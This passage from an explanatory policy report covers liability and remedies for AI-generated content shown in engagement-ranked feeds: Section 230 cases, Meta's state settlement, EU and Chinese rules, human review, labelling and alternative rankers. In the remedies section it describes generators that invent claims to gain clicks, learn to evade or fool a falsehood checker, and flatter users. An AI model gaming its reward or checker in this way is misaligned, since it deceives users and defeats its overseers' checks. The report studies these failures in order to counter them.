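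The opposing argument, that a generator only recombines what its users and training data supply, is plausible when the tool adds little. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a site loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, Meta would probably keep its protection if the shop's owner wrote "waterproof" and the generator only shortened her sentence. But if the generator invented the claim, Meta would have contributed the false part.

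If a company loses Section 230 immunity, a customer's lawsuit against it can continue, but the customer would still have to prove false advertising or some other legal wrong.

### Recommendations as the platform's own speech

The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, gave a different reason for not applying Section 230 in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's "For You" page showed her a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued, and a lower court dismissed the case under Section 230.

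The Third Circuit revived much of the lawsuit in August 2024. The Supreme Court had recently reasoned, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that a platform is expressing itself when it curates other people's posts. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech, so Section 230, which covers only speech provided by others, did not protect them. The judges noted that the case might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video.

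Other courts disagree. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a similar claim against Facebook by the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church attack. The court treated ranking posts as part of publishing, which Section 230 protects. In the states the Third Circuit covers (Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware), someone harmed by a closed pipeline could challenge both how an item was made and how it was recommended. Elsewhere, they might do better to focus on the generator.

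### Lawsuits over design

Plaintiffs can also argue that a product is dangerous regardless of what its users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. The Ninth Circuit allowed the suit because the claim concerned Snap's own design.

In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees many of the lawsuits about teenagers and social media, ruled that Section 230 barred product-defect claims over recommendation algorithms, endless feeds and missing time limits. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks, and over appearance-altering filters. Design claims therefore tend to be strongest when the harm from a feature doesn't depend on particular posts.

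State governments have since obtained much larger sums than private plaintiffs usually seek. New Mexico won a trial against Meta in 2026. The outcome included $375 million in civil penalties, a $567 million fund to address harm to children, and limits on how minors use the app, according to The New Republic's *Meta Caves With $17 Billion Settlement in Social Media Addiction Case*.

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by a large group of other states. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* confirmed the deal from a court filing. The states accused Meta of designing features to keep children hooked, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that the settlement ended a trial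 before Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland that had begun the week before. The settlement meant Mark Zuckerberg did not have to testify.

News reports differ on how many states joined the settlement. Most give 47, and Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'* lists New Mexico, Texas and Florida as the three that did not join.

The New Republic reports that Meta owes only 70% of the $17 billion settlement, or about $12 billion, unless TikTok and YouTube also agree to pay the states and introduce time limits. Free Press Journal's *Meta Agrees To $17 Billion Settlement Over Teen Safety Lawsuit* reports that payments to states would total roughly $16 billion over ten years. Even that would average $1.6 billion a year, about 0.8% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

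The changes to the product may matter more. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit by default and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which a parent can lift. Meta must also offer teenagers a non-personalised feed, though few are likely to choose it, judging by TikTok's experience with its own such feed. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had said plaintiffs could not demand features like these time limits through product-defect claims, so the states may have gained by settling.

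Meta admitted no wrongdoing when it announced the settlement, which still needed a federal judge's approval. It sets no precedent on whether an engagement-based ranker is a defective product, and thousands of other lawsuits against Meta continue.

Similar claims may become possible in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. But its preamble excludes the content of digital files, so a person made ill by a feed would probably have to base a claim on the software that assembled it rather than on the individual videos.

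### The free-speech objection

Platforms argue that a feed resembles a newspaper's front page, and the First Amendment prevents the American government from dictating what an editor prints. The Supreme Court's majority in *Moody* supported them in part, writing that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show. The majority expressly left open whether this also holds for feeds that respond only to how users behave. A ranker that adds up predicted clicks and replies may be closer to that kind of feed than to a front page.

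Platforms therefore face a trade-off in how they describe ranking. Describing it as editorial judgement strengthens their First Amendment defence, but makes a court that follows *Anderson* more likely to treat recommendations as the platform's own speech. If they instead describe it as a neutral response to users, they have a stronger claim to Section 230 protection but a weaker claim to be editors.

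Supporters of regulation reply that governments can restrict design without favouring any viewpoint. A midnight block, for example, applies equally to chess lessons and campaign speeches. EU officials made a similar point about their TikTok case, telling reporters that it was not about removing content and that the videos they had studied were legal and within TikTok's rules.

Even so, the TikTok case depends partly on content, because the Commission focused on sadness and body image, where officials said the evidence was strongest. American courts usually apply their strictest test to rules that depend on subject matter, even if those rules are neutral between viewpoints. A limit on consecutive videos about dieting would be such a rule, whereas an order to stop using viewing time to recommend videos would apply to every subject.

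California's law on addictive feeds restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the law stand but blocked a provision on hiding "like" counts because it singled out a particular kind of content. Meta agreed to a similar restriction in its settlement, which a company can do even if a legislature could not have imposed it.

Generated content also raises the question of whose speech it is. In a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. If other courts follow her, a closed pipeline would have a weaker free-speech defence than a feed of human posts.

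### China's rules

China regulates generators and rankers together to an unusual extent. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, cover algorithms that generate content as well as those that rank, filter or personalise it. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not design algorithms that induce addiction. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

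Separate rules from August 2023 make a company that offers generative AI to the public legally responsible as a content producer, so it cannot easily claim to be only a host or toolmaker. American courts have yet to settle whether such a company can make that claim.

Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Companies that generate content must add a label people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the item is AI-generated. If they don't find it, they must label the item as possibly generated when the uploader says it is AI-made, and as suspected of being generated when only their own checks suggest it. Europe's Article 50 places no equivalent duty on platforms that distribute generated items.

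These 2022 rules also illustrate the free-speech objection. They restrain addictive design, but they also require recommendation services to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", and so to favour certain views in their rankings.

### Whether any duty covers the whole pipeline

No rule described here explicitly requires a company to test its generator and ranker together. The table shows how protection and duties change with an item's origin. Except where stated, it assumes that the platform is large enough for the DSA's strictest rules to apply. Several entries are predictions about questions that courts have not settled.

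| Item on a ranked feed | Does Section 230 protect the platform? | Must the platform assess the risk under the DSA? |
|---|---|---|
| A person's post | Usually, but perhaps not in the Third Circuit if the ranker recommended it | Yes |
| A content farm's generated video | The same | Yes |
| An advertisement the platform's tool rewrote | Doubtful for whatever the tool added | Yes |
| A video the platform made for one viewer | Probably not | Yes on a very large platform, probably not in a separate app |

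Article 34 of the DSA comes closest to requiring platforms to assess generation and ranking together. It covers a service's "related systems", and its risk categories apply regardless of how many systems contributed to a harm. In the previous section's hypothetical pipeline, the generator and the ranker each passed their own tests. A platform could hardly assess that pipeline without examining how the two work together.

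Yet Vergnolle found that X's first three annual reports never mentioned Grok as a risk. She argues that each version of Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed all of them. She wants the Commission to make clear that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their assessments as they choose. If the Commission accepts her argument, Article 34 would require large platforms to assess their generators along with their rankers. Otherwise, a company might avoid the duty by putting its generator in a separate subsidiary.

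The AI Act could make such an omission worse. According to its preamble, when a very large platform builds an AI model into its service, the DSA's risk process covers that model, and the corresponding duties in the AI Act are normally presumed fulfilled. If the platform then leaves the generator out of its DSA report, it might appear that neither law requires the generator to be assessed. The presumption does not apply to significant risks that the DSA does not cover, once someone has identified them.

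The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, could in principle apply to a whole pipeline. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Proving purpose would be difficult if the manipulation resulted from training on clicks and no one at the company intended it.

The EU has proposed further rules on rankers. Martin reports that the KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Isola expects a separate proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, to let consumers switch off features such as autoplay. As described, neither proposal covers generators trained on engagement.

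Services that show only machine-generated content may also escape the DSA's strictest rules. The Act defines an online platform as a host that stores information provided by its users and distributes it to the public. An app that makes each video itself, for one viewer, arguably does neither, so it might not count as a very large online platform even if it had hundreds of millions of users.

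## Ways to restore human judgement

Companies could do a good deal that no law yet requires. Nobody can review every item a closed pipeline makes, so most remedies apply human judgement at other points, such as the rules for training and ranking or the few items that will reach the most people. Some of these remedies are already widely used, while others are little more than proposals.

| Stage | Remedy | How far it has got |
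|---|---|---|
| Generation | Keep engagement data out of training | Some products, including Meta's first ad text model |
| Generation | Penalise falsehood in the reward | Small experiments |
| Publication | Have people check items before they spread widely | In use on Snapchat's Spotlight |
| Labelling | Watermarks, signed records and visible labels | Billions of items, with large gaps |
| Selection | Rank by what people say they want | Small experiments, when used on its own |
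| Selection | Favour items that opposing groups both approve | At scale for X's Community Notes, but not for its main feed |
| Selection | Let users limit AI content or choose another ranker | A few platforms |
| Payment | Stop paying for bulk generated content | YouTube and Snapchat, in part |
| Learning | Keep a permanent comparison group | Twitter, for its ranker only |

### What the generator learns

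A company can decline to train its generator on engagement. Its advertisements would probably get fewer clicks, since click-through rates in the Facebook test of AdLlama were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model than with the one trained on examples. But an operator could still restore the feedback loop without changing the model's weights, by pasting last week's best advertisements into the prompt, so an effective rule would have to cover prompts and selection too. Under such a rule, the boot shop's owner could still read the results herself and decide what to change.

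The alternative is to keep the engagement reward and subtract points for falsehood. Suppose an invented claim raises the reward by g, and a checker catches a share d of such claims and subtracts P points each time. Inventing claims then stops paying only if:

d · P > g, or P > g / d

If g is 0.3 and the checker catches 60% of invented claims, P must be more than 0.5. But no penalty can deter a kind of falsehood that the checker never catches, and training will push the generator towards that kind. Something similar happened in the chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues, where filtering out lies about failed bookings led the chatbot to talk users out of travelling. With a large penalty, the generator also learns to leave out true claims that the checker wrongly flags.

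In the Old Bailey experiment, penalising dishonest tactics also made the simulated prosecutors much less persuasive. A company that depends on clicks would face a similar loss if it penalised dishonest content. To test whether the penalty works, it needs a second checker that was not used in training, because a generator that has learned to fool the first checker will still pass it.

### Checking the items that will travel furthest

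Views are so unevenly spread that reviewers can cover much of what people see by checking a small fraction of items. Suppose a platform receives a million generated items a day, with these invented view counts:

- 900,000 items average 50 views.
- 90,000 average 1,000 views.
- 9,000 end up between 10,000 and 100,000 views, and average 30,000.
- 1,000 pass 100,000 views, and average 400,000.

That makes 805 million views. The platform pauses an item just before it passes a threshold and releases it only after someone has checked it. Each check takes three minutes, and each reviewer spends five hours a day checking items.

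| Items checked | Number per day | Reviewers needed | Share of views that come after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before publication | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Those about to pass 10,000 views | 10,000 | 100 | 71% |
| Those about to pass 100,000 views | 1,000 | 10 | 37% |

With the lower threshold, one hundredth of the staff covers 71% of the views. The other 29% are views of items that never reach the threshold and the first 10,000 views of each item that does. If the ranker can predict reach well, the platform can send items for review earlier and cover more views. Snapchat has described a version of this for Spotlight, where people review videos before they can reach a large audience.

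A farm could evade the check by uploading 100 near-copies of a video that each stop at 9,000 views. The platform could respond by counting the views of similar videos together. It has no similar fix for a video made for one viewer, which will never pass any threshold, or for harms that reach only a few susceptible people.

Reviewers can check a random sample of these items. If 1% of items are harmful, a sample of 1,000 estimates that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The company can use the estimate to see whether a change to the generator has raised the rate, but sampling stops almost none of the harmful items. Viewers would also have to accept that a stranger might watch a video made from their personal data.

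### When approval is not judgement

The newspaper editor described at the start looked at each item, but a reviewer who approves 3,000 items an hour has only 1.2 seconds for each. She can't watch a 30-second video in that time, let alone check whether the boots in it are waterproof.

If a reviewer approves everything, an item she has approved is as likely to be harmful as one she has never seen. She still makes the right decision 99% of the time if only 1% of items are harmful. With the same mix of items, a reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful ones and approves everything else reduces the harmful share of approved items to about 0.1%. A company can tell these two reviewers apart by mixing items it knows to be harmful into the queue and counting how many each one stops.

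A reviewer also needs to be free to reject content. If she has a quota of 3,000 items an hour and must write a reason for each rejection, she can meet it only by approving nearly everything. Such a reviewer may be worse than none, because the company can blame her when something goes wrong and may claim the AI Act's exemption for public-interest text that a person has reviewed.

Some bulk decisions are real judgements, however. The boot shop's owner can read one template and a list of ten permitted claims, think about them for an hour, and approve every advertisement that the software assembles from them. She has judged the rule for making the advertisements, and she can answer for it as long as the software can't add claims that aren't on the list.

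### Whether labels reach the viewer

Labels tell viewers that a machine made an item and leave the judgement to them. Two technologies carry this information from the generator to the platform. C2PA, an industry standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to the file. The generator's software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed. Anyone can delete the record, though, and a screenshot doesn't include it. SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, is part of the picture itself, so it is harder to lose, but reading it requires a special detector.

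Neither helps if platforms ignore the marks. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, which a team of legal scholars and computer scientists ran that September. The table shows the share of uploads that each platform labelled.

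| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |

Instagram may have improved greatly, but the two tests used different files, and the September test included only 17 Instagram uploads. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, the outcome in March depended on the platform, how the item was made and the uploader's device. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March test. In September, YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video it received.

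Few of these failures were due to missing marks, since 15 of the 17 files in the September test carried a machine-readable mark. Platforms also removed most marks during upload, although those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can detect survived. A labelled video that someone downloads and posts elsewhere may therefore lack its C2PA record. Some labels are also easy to miss. In a larger collection of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of the labels on Instagram appeared only in the description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

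Platforms label less of the content that people have reason to disguise. The researchers searched for terms such as "war" and "flood" and found 43 deepfakes among 400 posts. Platforms had labelled only 14 of the 43. The deepfakes in the full sample, which also covered searches about AI, had a median of 160,000 views, so a human check at 100,000 views would have stopped more than half of them for inspection. The study is small and has not been peer reviewed, and its searches favoured posts that the platforms were recommending. The researchers identified deepfakes by eye, so they probably missed the most convincing ones.

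Advertisers seem to disclose even less. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The software flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11 of the advertising files it scanned from 509 brands, and only two of those flagged disclosed AI use. That rate implies a scan of roughly 37,000 files, so even if the software wrongly flagged one in 20 genuine files, more than 1,500 of the flagged files would contain AI media.

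Viewers can't easily check for themselves whether content is AI-generated, either. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* looked at 13 companies in August 2026 and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own generator.

Labelling is still the remedy companies use most widely. TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, up from 1.3 billion ten months earlier, according to Canal 26's *TikTok ya etiquetó más de 3.000 millones de videos creados con IA* (2026). These totals don't show what share of its AI-generated videos TikTok labels.

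### What labels do to viewers

Labels make people somewhat more sceptical of misleading AI images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images that had actually circulated. In the first of two experiments, a label saying AI had generated the image reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. In the second, a label that also warned the image could mislead reduced belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

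Even a blunt warning leaves some of a deepfake's influence intact. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of an official admitting to taking a bribe, then asked them to rate his guilt from −3 to 3. In one of their three experiments, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 after a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. People who saw a version with the confession inaudible averaged −0.29, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. The official was fictional, so some participants may have treated even a fake video as a clue to the story.

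In the same experiment, however, a general warning that deepfakes exist lowered belief in a real video of the confession from 2.18 to 1.49.

Labels also affect what people do on a live platform. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared responses to TikTok posts before and after TikTok required creators to disclose AI content. Disclosure reduced engagement, and Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* puts the drop in likes at 7% to 8%. The published version of *Made with AI*, which reports eight experiments alongside the TikTok data, attributes the drop in engagement to viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they think she made less effort. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports on a Danish study that found the largest drop for emotional posts.

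In an engagement-driven pipeline, a small drop like this could add up. In the earlier example, each round of ranking multiplied by 1.2 the odds that an item was AI-generated, and the AI share rose from 10% to 41% in ten rounds. If every generated item had a label, and labels reduced the multiplier by 7.5%, to 1.11, the share would reach only 24%. But the same drop gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

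The main objection to labels is that they identify the tool used, not whether the content is true. Chakrabarti, who works on advertising labels at Meta but writes for himself, points out in *AI Labels Don’t Tell Consumers Whether An Ad’s Claims Are Real* that an ad with an AI-made background can get the same label as one with an invented customer. He also describes how users cited Sora clips of police pepper-spraying protesters as evidence despite the visible watermarks. Labels may also make unlabelled items look more trustworthy than they are. European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* gives the example of genuine riot footage that people reused to support false claims about French school protests.

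A label that describes what AI changed, such as "the customer in this advertisement is not real", would answer Chakrabarti's objection. Software can't write such a label from a watermark, so somebody who knows how the item was made would have to write it.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

Milli and colleagues found less anger in feeds built from tweets people said they wanted. Vendrov and Nixon suggest how a platform might learn such preferences. Once a month, it would show each user how she had divided her time between, say, politics and sport, ask for her ideal division, and steer the feed towards it. But they note that almost nobody uses detailed controls. Wang and colleagues hope people will say more about what they want once they can do so in conversation.

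A platform can also survey a small share of its users and train a model to predict how the rest would answer. If one user in 1,000 answers one question a day, a platform with 100 million daily users gets 100,000 answers a day. Clicks are far more plentiful, so the model would predict survey answers less accurately than clicks.

But stated approval is still a proxy. The ChatGPT update that flattered users in April 2025 was trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, which people gave deliberately. Asking people a day later whether something was worth their time might reduce this problem, because the flattery has had time to wear off. Stated preferences can also be partisan. In the Twitter study, ranking posts by stated preferences mainly removed attacks on the reader's own side.

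Bridging-based ranking deals with partisanship by favouring items that people on different sides approve. X uses it for Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. Its model treats each rating roughly as:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X's Community Notes system infers raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, and it shows a note if the note's estimated quality passes a threshold. Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another. A partisan note that appeals to 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller one gets 74% approval overall, while a note that appeals to 60% of each camp gets 60%, so a simple vote favours the partisan note. The model in effect estimates how someone halfway between the camps would rate each note, which gives 50% for the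 partisan note and 60% for the other.

Notes can also disclose AI use when the post itself doesn't. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study of X posts with Community Notes, in which 11% of the notes referred to AI generation but only 1% of the posts mentioned AI in their captions.

A feed's ranker could apply the same formula to likes. The angry post about the closed footpath would then score lower if only walkers liked it, even if it were entirely true. The formula would do little against AI slop, since people of all parties may enjoy generated kitten videos. It also can't score a video made for one viewer, because there are no other viewers' likes to compare with hers.

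### Letting users decide

Some people would like to see less AI content. AI Directory's *Platforms label AI content but lack filters to hide it* summarises a report by The Verge, which found that Pinterest and DeviantArt let users reduce how much of it they see. But the settings were hard to find, and The Verge's writer still saw many posts that looked AI-made. When asked about plans for such filters, Google had nothing to share, and TikTok and Spotify did not reply.

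A filter for AI-generated content can remove only the items that the platform has labelled. Suppose 20% of a feed is AI-generated. If the platform labels 61% of those items, the overall rate in the September upload test, removing every labelled item reduces the AI-generated share to about 9%. If the platform labels only a third, the share falls to about 14%.

Snapchat has instead banned recommendations of wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, even when their creators disclose the use of AI, according to Engadget's *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight*. The ban affects all viewers, whereas only 0.2% of TikTok's users chose the feed without profiling. But creators may now keep their audience by hiding their use of AI rather than disclosing it. Snapchat concedes that "no detection system is perfect", as Shah (2026) reports in *Snapchat Spotlight blocks AI-generated videos to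 reward real creators*. It also still allows videos that people have edited with its own AI tools.

Users could also choose a ranker from another company. The social network Bluesky already lets outsiders build feeds that its users can pick, and the browser extensions described earlier show that outsiders can reorder a feed even without the platform's cooperation. An outside ranker needs data about its users, which creates a privacy risk. Some users may also choose a ranker that promotes angrier content than the platform's own does. If a platform generates each item for one viewer, an outside ranker has nothing to rank unless the platform also lets it instruct the generator.

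### Ending payment for bulk content

Platforms can stop paying farms that upload videos for money. Snapchat has made fully AI-generated videos ineligible for payment, and YouTube has blocked payouts for generic or template-based AI content, according to Digital Trends' *Snapchat’s Spotlight algorithm now favors human-made videos over AI-generated ones*. In January 2026 YouTube also closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views under its policy on inauthentic content, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*.

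How many videos a platform must catch depends on how cheaply the farm can make them. In the earlier example, each video cost 50 cents, 1% of videos took off, and each of those earned $100. If the platform withholds payment for a share d of the successful ones, the farm breaks even when:

d = 1 − c / (q · R)

Here c is the cost of a video, q the success rate and R the payment. The platform has to catch half of the successful videos to make this farm unprofitable. If the cost per video falls to five cents, the platform has to catch 95%, and a detector strict enough to do that would probably also deny payment to some people who made their videos themselves.

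Farms may have other income, such as selling goods to their followers. Payment rules also don't apply to a company that generates content for its own feed. When Meta's tools write an advertisement, Meta receives the money.

### Keeping some people outside the system

A company could keep a random 1% of users permanently outside the optimised system to learn whether its pipeline is good for people in the long run, which it can't learn from the other remedies. These users' feeds would contain no generated items and wouldn't adapt to engagement. Twitter did something close to this for ranking by keeping a group of users on a chronological feed. The Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, summarises a related proposal by Nathaniel Lubin to monitor at-risk groups, such as teenagers, with public-health tools.

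The group should be permanent because short tests can reward the wrong thing. In a two-week test, a sudden taste for disaster videos might look like a success. The company should also assign people to a version when they sign up, before ranking can influence whom they follow, as it may have in Meta's 2020 experiment. And it must track people who leave, or it will compare only those who liked each version enough to stay.

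Such a group need not be expensive. If its members brought in 10% less revenue than other users, Meta would lose 0.1% of its revenue, or about $200 million a year at 2025 levels. If 5,000 people in each group answered a survey, Meta would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in opinion of about 0.06 standard deviations, half the shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X. Responses from this group, which the pipeline has influenced less, could also help correct the next model's training data.

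But no control group on a social network is fully isolated, so the comparison would probably understate the pipeline's effect. A company could reduce this problem by assigning whole regions instead of individuals, though with 20 or 30 regions it could detect only large effects. It would also have to publish the results, including those unfavorable to its product.
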